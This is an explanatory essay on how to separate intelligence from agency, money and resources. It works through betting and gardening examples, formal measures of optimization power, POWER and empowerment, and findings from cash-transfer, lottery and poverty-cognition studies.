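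The kitten experiment is good evidence that animals need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight. But the tests all measured movement, so we can't tell from them whether the passive kittens had learned to predict what they would see next. And even if every mind on Earth evolved to guide action, it wouldn't follow that every later form of intelligence has to act. People probably began counting to keep track of things like animals and debts, but mathematicians now study infinite sets that nobody will ever need to count. The professor with auto-activation deficit is a more direct example, since he kept much of his knowledge and ability to reason after he had almost stopped using them on his own initiative.

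An enactivist could reply that what a predictor does isn't cognition, because nothing matters to it. We would then need another word for the ability that makes a good forecaster better than a machine that always answers 50%, and we could still ask whether that ability can exist without goals. The enactive argument is stronger against the idea that a creature could acquire its intelligence from scratch by watching. But a predictor can still learn from trials that people have run, as in the vaccine example.

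### Whether current AI has agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote of ChatGPT and similar systems, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." ChatGPT affects the world, as a sea wave does, but it can also learn to improve its effects. Floridi argues that it does this without understanding anything. When he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to answer "Laura". He compared it to a lazy student who pieces together an essay from a dozen sources.

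Whether Floridi is right depends on what "intelligence" and "agency" mean. He takes intelligence to mean understanding and reflection, so he can say that a system learns and still call it unintelligent. If intelligence means the ability to learn, the ChatGPT he describes is intelligent, and its failure on one riddle shows only a gap in its ability. His idea of agency is undemanding. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the criteria he developed with J. W. Sanders in 2004 are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and don't include having a goal. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models have some intelligence but may not be agents, because some things must be "up to" an agent.

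Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, reach a verdict similar to Floridi's with a formula. They describe any interaction by a state S, an action A and the resulting state S′, and define a quantity called bi-predictability:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is uncertainty in bits. MI is the number of bits by which knowing the state and the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Outside quantum physics, P can't be more than 1/2. A system has agency if it meets three conditions:

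- **Choice:** its state doesn't fully determine its action.
- **Effect:** its action changes what happens next, beyond what the state already predicts.
- **Asymmetry:** predicting the result from the state and action is not equally as hard as working backwards. The difference in uncertainty between the two, ΔH, is not zero.

None of these conditions requires a goal, so a device without one can meet all three. Suppose a device checks a lamp once a second and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the lamp's switch. The lamp's state, the coin and the result each have one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the first two settles the third, so P is 1/3. Knowing only the result leaves one bit unknown about the other two, so ΔH is −1. If the device flips the switch every time instead, its action has no uncertainty, P rises to 1/2, and it no longer counts as an agent.

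| System | P | ΔH | Agent by this definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum (simulated) | 0.48 | about 0 | No |
| Lamp, switch flipped every time | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| Lamp, switch flipped by coin toss | 0.33 | −1 | Yes |
| Simulated running robot, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.33 | −0.56 | Yes |

Hafez and colleagues measured the pendulum and the robot, and the lamp figures follow from their formula. The problem is clearer with a third device, which always turns the lamp off. Suppose visitors leave the lamp on half the time. The device has something like a goal and never fails, but its state fully determines its action, so it isn't an agent. Its P is zero because the lamp always ends up off.

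The same condition determines whether language models count as agents. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Hafez and colleagues count language models as having choice because developers usually set the temperature above zero. At zero, a model always picks the most likely word, so by this definition it would no longer be an agent. *AI Narrative Breakdown* objects to this kind of reasoning because the developers decided to include the randomness.

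Their definition of intelligence is much stricter. It requires learning, which they agree current systems do, but also self-monitoring and the ability to change what the system can observe and do. A system passes their test for self-monitoring if it computes P from its own interactions. Hardly any system could pass unless its designers had built P into it, and it is unclear whether people pass. Hafez and colleagues note that the thalamus, a part of the brain, receives copies of both sensory signals and movement commands, but they don't claim that it calculates P.

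P may still be useful to engineers. When the researchers disturbed the simulated robot, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors, a monitor based on P and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on the robot's reward detected 44%. But a measure that helps detect a failing robot doesn't necessarily distinguish agency from intelligence well. *E. coli* would probably count as an agent under the same three conditions, since its tumbles are partly random and affect where it goes. It would then be classified as having "agency but not intelligence", the same as a language model that has learned from a large part of everything people have written.

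## Two bettors with unequal money: how to count resources apart from intelligence

Bacteria, wasps and brain-injured patients differ in what their bodies and nervous systems can do. Two healthy people with similar brains may still differ enormously in what they can achieve because one has more money. The easiest way to see how far money can make up for a lack of understanding is to invent a case where both can be expressed as numbers.

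Ana and Ben bet on the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A bookmaker offers even odds, and on every toss Ana and Ben each split all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Ana knows the true probability of heads and has $1. Ben believes it is 70% and has $1,000.

A head multiplies Ana's money by 1.8 and Ben's by 1.4. A tail multiplies hers by 0.2 and his by 0.6. In the long run, Ana's money grows by about 0.531 doublings per toss, like the bettor's in Kelly's scheme, and Ben's grows by about 0.363 (0.9 × log₂ 1.4 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.6). The gap of 0.168 is also how many extra bits per toss Ben would need if he used his beliefs to compress the results.

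Ben's head start is a factor of 1,000, or 9.97 doublings. Ana gains 0.168 doublings on him with each toss, so she typically catches up after about 59 tosses. If exactly nine tosses in ten land heads, their money grows like this:

| Tosses | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $40 | $12,400 |
| 30 | $62,000 | $1.9 million |
| 60 | $3.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

Luck can make Ana overtake Ben sooner or later than expected, but even if every toss landed heads, she would need 28 tosses. Her chance of being ahead is 4% after 30 tosses and 88% after 100. But no bookmaker would still be taking their bets after 100 tosses, so Ben would probably finish richer despite understanding the coin less well. If the minimum bet were $5, Ana couldn't play at all.

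Now suppose both want $20,000 after ten tosses. Ben succeeds if all ten land heads, which happens 35% of the time. Ana can't succeed, because ten heads would leave her with only $357. Anyone who judged intelligence by whether people reach their goals would rank Ben higher. But if they swapped starting money, Ana would have a 74% chance and Ben would have none.

Ana's advantage is that she knows the coin's bias, and it lasts only because Ben never learns it. Suppose he instead started with no opinion about the bias and learned it by the method of imaginary tosses. Over the first 1,000 tosses, he would typically gain about 5.4 fewer doublings than Ana. He would still be about 24 times as rich as her, and she would need more than 500,000 tosses to overtake him. Knowing the bias from the start is therefore worth much less against a rich rival who can learn it.

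### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a general measure of how strongly a person, a machine or a process like evolution steers events. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and the order in which the person or process prefers them. Then:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

Someone who achieves a one-in-a-million outcome exerts about 20 bits.

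Suppose a town has 1,024 flats to let, and two tenants agree on how to rank them. One tenant reads every advertisement for a month, but the best flat she can afford ranks 128th. She exerts log₂ (1,024/128) = 3 bits. The other is rich, glances at a few of the most expensive flats and takes the one that ranks fourth, exerting 8 bits. These figures are a reasonable measure of what each tenant achieved, but the rich tenant's extra 5 bits came from his money.

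A reader, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, commented under *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a longer account of the same idea, that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky, who defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", replied that he didn't directly equate it with the number of bits someone exerts in a single domain. Under his definition, a person must be effective at many different things and do them without waste.

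Other readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* described cases that separate intelligence from optimization power more sharply. If someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he can achieve more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A brilliant AI that has sensors but no way of affecting the world exerts no optimization power, like a locked-in patient who can't communicate. And an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can exert at most about one bit of optimization power because the goal is so easy, even if it builds machines across the solar system to make sure of it.

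The number of bits is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. One reader compared two tasks in which a program must print ten million ones and zeros. In the first, the digits must all be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but writing a good song is much harder than printing ten million ones. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because a person immediately thinks of a short program for it. Someone who could only submit random guesses and hear "yes" or "no" would find it harder than the song.

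This is a fair defence of the measure as a description of outcomes, but it also means the measure leaves out what intelligence, in the learning sense, is supposed to explain. Noticing that all the digits must match is a small act of compression, and it replaces an impossibly long search with one line of code.

Another complaint was that repetition raises the score. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states exerts 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, it exerts 6 bits, although it is no better than before. The reader who noticed this suggested dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 3 again. Yudkowsky had already suggested a more ambitious division.

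### Dividing by resources

*Optimization* recommends measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Yudkowsky was thinking of evolution, which produced butterflies. Human engineers still can't do that, but evolution needed vastly more time and material than they use, so he concluded that it is stupid by human standards. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the "optimization power" concept, and adopted Yudkowsky's division to distinguish agents that achieve the same results using different amounts of resources.

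Division works well for Ana and Ben. Over ten typical tosses, Ana turns each dollar into about $40 and Ben turns each dollar into about $12, whichever wallet they start with, so the ratio correctly ranks the better forecaster higher. But this works only because a bettor's winnings are proportional to the stake, and few other activities have results proportional to the resources put in.

A gardener, for example, uses her best soil first and then worse soil. Suppose she grows 20√R kilos of tomatoes when she spends R dollars. With $100 she grows 200 kilos, or 2 kilos per dollar. With $900 she grows 600 kilos, or 0.67 kilos per dollar. By this measure she is a third as intelligent with $900 as with $100, though only her budget has changed.

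One could count only the resources a task requires, which works well for a single task of fixed size. If the gardener can grow 200 kilos for $100, she can still do so after winning the lottery, and her unspent winnings shouldn't lower her score. But her score still depends on which task she is given, because growing 600 kilos costs her $900, which brings her back to 0.67.

Computing time causes the same problem. A program that picks outcomes at random and keeps the best one will reach about 10 bits after 1,000 tries and about 20 bits after a million. Its score falls from 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002, so the same program appears 500 times less intelligent when it runs longer.

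*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by calculations gives them equal scores, though Yudkowsky thought the second was probably much better designed. A trillion random tries would reach about 40 bits, and two trillion would reach about 41. If each try takes only one calculation, the first mind could be guessing blindly, while the second has found something about half a trillion times rarer than two trillion blind guesses would be likely to find.

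He admitted that the division was "handwaving" and meant that one should pay attention to resources. He still thought some adjustment was necessary, because otherwise evolution would look as intelligent as human engineers, who would do far better than evolution if they had billions of years and as many experiments.

### The production function

Hanson had suggested that Yudkowsky use what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. The gardener's production function is 20√R whether she has $100 or $900. On this view, the whole curve describes her ability, and her money only determines where she is on it. A grant moves her along the curve. If she learns to prune properly, the curve rises and she grows more tomatoes for the same money.

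Hanson also wanted to look at how quickly output rises as an input increases. When the gardener has $100, the next dollar adds about one kilo, and when she has $900, it adds about a third of a kilo. Yudkowsky objected that this still divides output by input, just in small increments. He was right that a single rate is no better than a single ratio, since both fall as the gardener gets richer. But his objection doesn't apply to the complete curve, which stays the same as she gets richer.

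Comparing whole curves doesn't always show who is better overall, because the curves can cross. Suppose the gardener's neighbour always grows one kilo per dollar, perhaps because he rents a large field and plants it by machine. With $100 he grows 100 kilos and she grows 200. With $400 they both grow 400 kilos. With $900 he grows 900 and she grows 600. She is better at gardening with less than $400 and he is better with more, so the curves don't determine which of them is better overall.

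Choosing a standard budget would settle the comparison, but a different budget might reverse the result. Averaging over many budgets, as Legg and Hutter average over environments, would make the answer depend on the weights. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to accept a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking. The comparison is clear if one curve is higher at every budget, as Ana's is than Ben's, provided that both bet on enough tosses for luck to matter little.

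A commenter proposed treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence. A human brain that suddenly had ten times as many memories, for example, might work better or might be overwhelmed. The proposal seems a sensible way to describe the neighbour, who gardens badly on a small budget but can use a large one. It doesn't produce a single ranking, though, because someone would still have to decide how to weigh a good result with large resources against a poor result with small ones.

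Yudkowsky had other objections to the economic approach. Economists usually add up different inputs and outputs at their market prices, but those prices depend on how well buyers judge what they are buying, so foolish investors can distort them. Economists also can't use prices to measure something like the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy itself sets them. And the output of thinking is often hard to count. A second copy of a computer file is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first, so an engineer who copies a design a thousand times hasn't done a thousand times as much.

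A more basic problem is that the curve includes everything that affects the output except money. The gardener's curve depends on her soil, the weather and her strength as well as on what she knows. If she moved to a drier county, her curve would fall while her understanding of tomatoes stayed the same. A production function therefore separates ability from budget, but it separates intelligence from other advantages only if we compare gardeners who work the same land with the same tools.

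### Whether wealth is outside the agent

The difference between intelligence and wealth or power also came up in the comments on another of Yudkowsky's October 2008 posts, *Belief in Intelligence*. In the post, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player. A weaker player can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win, because the weaker player knows Kasparov wants to win and trusts his ability to do it. A reader pointed out that people also call an agent's ability to achieve its goals "wealth" or "power", and asked whether Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from these or treat the words as synonyms.

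Another reader answered that wealth and intelligence are both kinds of power, but wealth is outside the agent and intelligence is inside. If the environment changes and the agent doesn't, the agent's wealth may go up or down while its intelligence stays the same. When Ana and Ben swapped wallets, Ana's chance of reaching $20,000 rose from zero to 74%, but she knew as much about the coin as before. Someone else added that power is the potential to change the world, whereas optimization is the act of changing it. A rich man who is asleep, for example, has plenty of power but isn't optimizing anything.

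The reader who drew the line between inside and outside also saw a weakness in the distinction, which may become a matter of convention if it is hard to say where an agent ends. For example, if someone's usual level of intelligence depends on a certain food or drug, it could count as part of the person, like the structure of their brain, or as part of an environment that affects how well the brain works.

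KD, the apathetic stroke patient, shows that this can matter in practice. Money clearly sped up his eye movements only when he was on medication. We could count the tablets as part of his environment, in which case KD is an apathetic man whom doctors have placed in good circumstances, or as part of him, in which case the treatment changed him. Most people would probably prefer the second description, because the drug works by changing how his brain responds. But KD would have to buy the tablets, and could lose them along with his other possessions.

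Notebooks raise a similar difficulty. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. A thief who takes the notebook damages Otto's mind if they are right, but takes only his property if the mind stops at the skull.

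Money can also buy other people's thinking. One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy a phone designed by clever engineers instead of designing one. Ben could buy Ana's thinking very cheaply. Over ten typical tosses, he would end up with $12,400 by following his own beliefs and $39,700 by following hers. He could pay her $1,000 out of the winnings and still have about three times as much as he would without her, while she would earn far more than the $40 she could make by betting her own dollar.

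Ben on his own still believes the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but Ben and his adviser, Ana, together bet as well as anyone could. If the bookmaker changed the coin and Ana went home, Ben would have nobody to tell him the new odds. A practical test is to take away the notebook, the drug or the adviser and see how well the person can learn something new. This shows how much of the ability depended on the thing removed, though it doesn't determine whether that thing was part of the person.

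The boundary is therefore partly conventional, though some conventions are more useful than others. An examination board can allow calculators or ban them, and either rule makes for a fair comparison as long as it applies to everyone. Comparisons become unfair when the boundary is drawn differently for each person, as when someone credits a minister with the work of his civil servants but judges his opponent alone. A bank balance is a much easier case than Otto's notebook, because it doesn't store what its owner knows and another person can use it equally well the next day.

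Swapping wallets works for Ana and Ben because their beliefs don't depend on their money. Real people may concentrate better once they stop worrying about rent, or may stop bothering to learn once they no longer have to. If so, changing their money, which is outside the agent, also changes how well they think or how much they know.

### Two formal measures of power

Researchers have also tried to measure power directly, rather than by what an agent achieves. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In its examples, money increases power and physical restraint takes it away.

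To turn this into a number, they imagine many possible goals, each of which assigns a reward to every situation the agent could be in. For each goal they calculate the most reward that the best possible choices could obtain, and then they average over the goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and V*(s) is the total reward that the best choices would bring. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

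The formula is simple for a traveller who must take a train and stay wherever it takes her. Her reward for each town is how much she would like it, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. If she can afford a ticket to only one town, her average reward is 1/2, so her power is 1/2.

Now someone gives her enough money to choose between two towns. The chance that both are worth less than some number x is x², so the better town is worth 2/3 on average, and her power rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With n towns, her power is n/(n + 1). If she could live in the second town only every other day, and cared about the distant future nearly as much as the present, her power would be 7/12, which is between the values for one town and two.

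The other measure, empowerment, does not involve goals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) credits it to Klyubin and colleagues in 2005 and describes it as a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors detect later. Channel capacity is the most information a connection can carry, and here the connection runs through the world. If the traveller used her choice of train to send a message to herself on arrival, her empowerment would be the length in bits of the longest message she could reliably send.

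With one ticket, the traveller can't send any message, so her empowerment is zero. With two she can send one bit, because each town can stand for a different answer. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes gives log₂ N bits. If bad signs at the station send her to the wrong town one time in ten, her empowerment with two tickets falls to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Ana gets the same number of doublings per toss from the coin, because in both cases a 10% error rate removes 0.469 bits from the one bit available without errors.

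| Towns she can choose from | Power | Empowerment | Average reward if she picks blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits | 0.50 |

Both measures rise with every ticket, though the traveller doesn't change. They describe what someone in her position could do if they chose as well as possible. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this explicit for empowerment, where the policy that reaches the maximum is used to score the person's situation, not to predict what they will do. The two measures are therefore closer to affordances than to agency as a whole.

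The last column shows that a traveller who knows nothing about the towns gains nothing from having more of them to choose from. If she can afford two tickets and recognises the better town with probability q, her average reward is (1 + q)/3. This is 0.5 when she guesses, 0.58 when she is right three times in four, and 0.67 when she always knows. With one ticket, knowing which town is better makes no difference. This fits the argument that intelligence and affordances multiply each other's effects.

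The two measures can give different results. Turner and colleagues point out that their measure of power depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal that counts is living in the first town, a ticket to the second adds no power, but it still adds a bit of empowerment. They prove that, in the example they analyse, the situation with more options has at least as much power under most weightings of the goals. Empowerment doesn't depend on a choice of goals, but an option that almost nobody wants counts like any other.

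Empowerment also depends on perception. If the traveller arrives blindfolded and can't tell one town from the other, none of her choices makes a difference she can detect, and her empowerment, as *Empowerment* defines it, is zero. A blindfold doesn't make her less intelligent, but sharper senses also improve learning, so this measure doesn't completely separate the means of acting from the means of finding out. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by counting differences in the world instead of differences in what the agent senses.

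Despite these differences, both measures give the expected answer: Ben's position has at least as much power and empowerment as Ana's, whatever he believes about the coin. This is because he can give away $999 and be in her position, but she can't put herself in his. To find out who understands the coin better, we have to compare their forecasts or the rates at which their money grows.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes combining everything in one ratio, empowerment per joule, which divides an agent's control over its future by the energy it uses. An engineer choosing between two robots for the same job might find this useful. But each extra bit of empowerment requires twice as many distinguishable outcomes, so if keeping each outcome available takes the same amount of energy, the ratio falls as the robot becomes more capable, just as the gardener's tomatoes per dollar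 fell when her budget grew.

More options can even harm someone who is bad at choosing. EVR, the accountant with frontal damage, already took a long time over small purchases. A larger shop would have given him more power and empowerment, but he would probably have taken even longer to decide.

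## People who were given money

Ana and Ben could swap wallets while their beliefs about the coin stayed the same. In real life, lotteries and randomised experiments come closest to this swap, because chance decides who gets the money. Researchers have used both to study what people do with unexpected money and, in a few cases, whether it affects test scores.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

The US charity GiveDirectly sends money to poor people's phones with no conditions. In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues studied a trial in which the charity paid every adult in some Kenyan villages and nobody in others. Some villages got monthly payments and a promise that these would continue for 12 years. Others got the same monthly payments for two years, and a third set got the two-year total in a lump sum. The monthly payments were about $50, according to NPR's *It's one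 of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). The researchers compared about 5,000 people in the 12-year group, 9,000 in the two-year group and 9,000 in the lump-sum group with nearly 12,000 people who got nothing.

The researchers surveyed the villages when all three groups had received roughly the same amount. Villages with the 12-year promise had 25% more non-farm businesses than villages without payments, and the net revenue of these businesses had nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. People worked fewer hours for wages and more hours for themselves, so their total hours hardly changed.

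Lump-sum recipients had 19% more businesses than people who got the same money monthly for two years, and their net revenue was 80% higher. A lump sum can cover a large upfront purchase, such as the motorbike someone needs to start a taxi business. Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, told NPR that a poor person may know of an excellent investment but have no way to borrow and no good way to save.

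Because villages were assigned payments at random, the groups should have been about equally intelligent and enterprising at the start. The lump sum more likely led to extra businesses by letting people buy things that monthly payments couldn't than by relieving their worries and so making them better at business. Depression fell in all three groups, and it fell least among the lump-sum recipients.

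NPR also reports that people on monthly payments pooled their money into lump sums. If twelve neighbours each put in $25 a month, for example, each can collect $300 once a year. Organising this takes initiative and planning, which suggests these villagers had lacked money more than drive.

Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, which is a reason for some caution, although the team registered its main outcomes in advance. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid-19 arrived, though they were still less hungry and less depressed than people without payments.

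Other trials have tracked effects for longer. J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households* describes an early one, by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, in which Kenyan recipients owned more, spent more and felt better after nine months. After three years, only the increase in what they owned remained. In a larger trial, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues estimated that each dollar of transfers produced about $2.50 of local economic activity, so neighbours who got nothing benefited too. Their *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (2023) reports early signs that areas with more transfers still had more or larger businesses five to seven years later.

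GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) gives the latest figure for the larger trial. Up to seven years after the payments, recipients were spending about 12% more than similar households that had received nothing. The charity has an obvious interest in this result, which the researchers haven't published. They expect to release ten-year results by mid-2027.

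GiveDirectly also describes a programme in Uganda that gave young people about $375 each. For up to four years they earned more and did more skilled work than people who had missed out, but by the ninth year the others had largely caught up. After twelve years, during the pandemic, men who had received the grant were earning 22% more again. In ordinary times, the money seems to have let people reach a position sooner that others eventually reached without it. (Applicants had to propose a trade or business beforehand, so this programme probably attracted people with more initiative than average.)

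Some people use money for goals other than earning more. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) found that Kenyan women who received transfers worked 51% less in the three months before and after giving birth. An earlier version also reported a 45% rise in hospital deliveries. Fewer infants died, although the death rate largely returned to its old level once the payments stopped. These women had probably used the money for something they cared about far more than their earnings, but they would seem less effective if agency were measured by hours worked.

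### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

American schemes usually pay too little, or for too short a time, to change someone's circumstances much. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 such schemes between 2017 and 2025. Together they paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or roughly $12,000 each.

The nonprofit OpenResearch studied a scheme that paid three times as much. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a random draw that gave 1,000 of 3,000 participants $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to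 have distorted the results.

One hope was that the money would free people to look for better work. WBUR's *The results are in on America's largest universal income experiment* (2024) includes an interview with Tomas Vargas Jr., who got $500 a month from an earlier scheme in Stockton, California. Before the payments, he had a part-time job with few prospects, and he was afraid to take a day off for a job interview because his employer might find out and fire him.

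The larger trial doesn't suggest that his difficulty is the usual one, or at least that money usually solves it.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 a month instead of $50 |
|---|---|
| Having a job | 3.9 percentage points less common |
| Average spell without work | 0.8 months longer, compared with 7.8 months in the $50 group |
| Hourly wage of those in work | No clear change; the data rule out a rise of more than 60 cents |
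| Starting a business | No clear change; the data rule out a rise of more than 2.6 points |
| Completing a degree | No clear change |
| Moving home | 4.1 points more common, compared with 43% |
| Moving to another labour market | 1.9 points more common, compared with 12% |

Recipients spent longer without work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in any of the job features they asked about, from wages and training to cancelled shifts and discrimination. If recipients had been turning down bad jobs, the jobs they eventually took should have been better. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job at all but seem to have sent fewer applications. They may have been choosier or felt less urgency. They applied for much the same kinds of jobs, which favours the second explanation.

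Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week and spent most of that time on leisure. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar of transfers, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. There is little sign that the money gave people more initiative, though leisure is a reasonable thing to want, so working less isn't a failure to pursue goals.

People who received the larger payment were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say they had an idea for a business or would start one within five years, but they didn't clearly start more businesses. The businesses people did start were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block. The effect grew over the three years, so some recipients may have needed more time.

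Kenyan recipients may have done better at this because a few hundred dollars can stock a village shop but won't pay the rent on a shop in Dallas. In addition, GiveDirectly paid whole villages, so a new shopkeeper's customers also had more to spend, whereas the American recipients lived among people whose incomes hadn't changed.

In both countries the money clearly gave people more options. The Americans bought more and moved more often, and parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*). It is much less certain that the money also raised initiative. The Kenyan results can be explained without any change in initiative, and the Americans showed more ambition but did not act much more.

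### Swedish lottery winners

Lottery prizes can be far larger than any sum researchers could afford to give away in an experiment. Sweden also keeps detailed records of health, income, schooling and crime, so researchers can follow winners and their children for many years without relying on surveys. They can treat prize size as random by comparing players who had the same chance of winning.

David Cesarini and his colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners work a little less, earning about one krona less per year for every 100 kronor they win. The effect starts immediately, lasts for years and is similar for men and women. It is small enough that most winners of moderate prizes keep their jobs.

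*Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) found no evidence that winning a lottery prize helps adults live longer, even though richer Swedes live longer on average. Its estimates rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as that correlation would suggest. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior* (also by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) found no significant effect on winners' chances of a criminal conviction.

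But winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found no sign that the difference faded. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The Americans on $1,000 a month, by contrast, felt better only in the first year, perhaps because they knew the payments would end.

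The results most relevant to intelligence concern the lottery winners' children. Cesarini and colleagues looked at their school results and, for sons, the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to conscripts. The effects were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small ones. Children from richer Swedish families generally do better at school, but this result suggests that money is not the main reason. Their parents may instead pass on genes, habits or an interest in books that help them.

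This may not hold in poorer countries. Cesarini and colleagues limit their conclusion to rich countries with extensive welfare systems, where the state already pays for schools and doctors. In the Kenyan trial, more children from lump-sum villages scored above 250 in the national exam at the end of primary school. GiveDirectly mentions a study from Nicaragua in which boys had stronger cognitive skills years later if their mothers had received cash during pregnancy. Exam scores depend on teaching as well as ability, but the Nicaraguan result suggests that severe poverty early in life can hold back intelligence itself.

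### Whether poverty lowers intelligence

Most people in the lottery studies were already financially comfortable. Money worries may make poor people think less well. If so, swapping their wealth with a richer person's would also improve their thinking.

Sugar-cane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu get most of their year's income at harvest. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, interviewed 464 of them before and after the harvest. 78% had pawned something in the fortnight before the first interview, and 4% in the fortnight before the second. The farmers solved problems from Raven's matrices and did a version of the Stroop task, in which the correct response to "5 5 5" is "three", the number of digits. On average, they solved 4.35 of the ten Raven's problems before the harvest and 5.45 afterwards. They were also 10% faster on the Stroop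 task after the harvest and made fewer mistakes.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Sugar mills spread the harvest over a few months, so a given month came before the harvest for some farmers and after it for others. This let the researchers separate the effect of the harvest from those of weather and festivals. At the time of the first test, 316 of the farmers had already cut their cane and were only waiting for the money. Their scores improved about as much as everyone else's, so hard physical work can't have been the cause. Another 100 farmers took the tests for the first time after the harvest and did about as well on Raven's as those who had taken it before.

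Mani and colleagues think that worrying about money takes up attention that people need for other problems. They tested this at a shopping mall in New Jersey by asking shoppers to think about how they would handle a car repair and then solve Raven's problems. Richer and poorer shoppers did equally well when the repair cost $150, but when it cost $1,500, the poorer ones did much worse and the richer ones did no worse. The gap was equivalent to about 13 IQ points, roughly the effect of losing a night's sleep. The farmers' improvement was equivalent to about 10 points.

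Later work has given only mixed support to the claim, implied by these figures, that poverty greatly reduces people's usable intelligence. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten reanalysed the mall experiments in 2013. Mani and colleagues had divided shoppers into "rich" and "poor" halves, which treats someone just below the middle like the poorest person in the sample. When Wicherts and Scholten used each shopper's actual income instead, they no longer found evidence that the expensive repair harmed poorer people more. Some tests were also so easy that many people got nearly everything right, which can create a false difference between the groups. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect remained when they pooled their experiments.

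In 2016, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey with cognitive tests shortly before or shortly after payday. Those waiting to be paid had less cash and spent less, but did just as well on the tests. They were more impatient about money, which isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, since $50 today is worth more to someone whose fridge is empty. *Structuring cash transfers* (Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus, 2026) similarly found that small changes in cash flow affected whether Kenyan villagers were willing to wait for a transfer.

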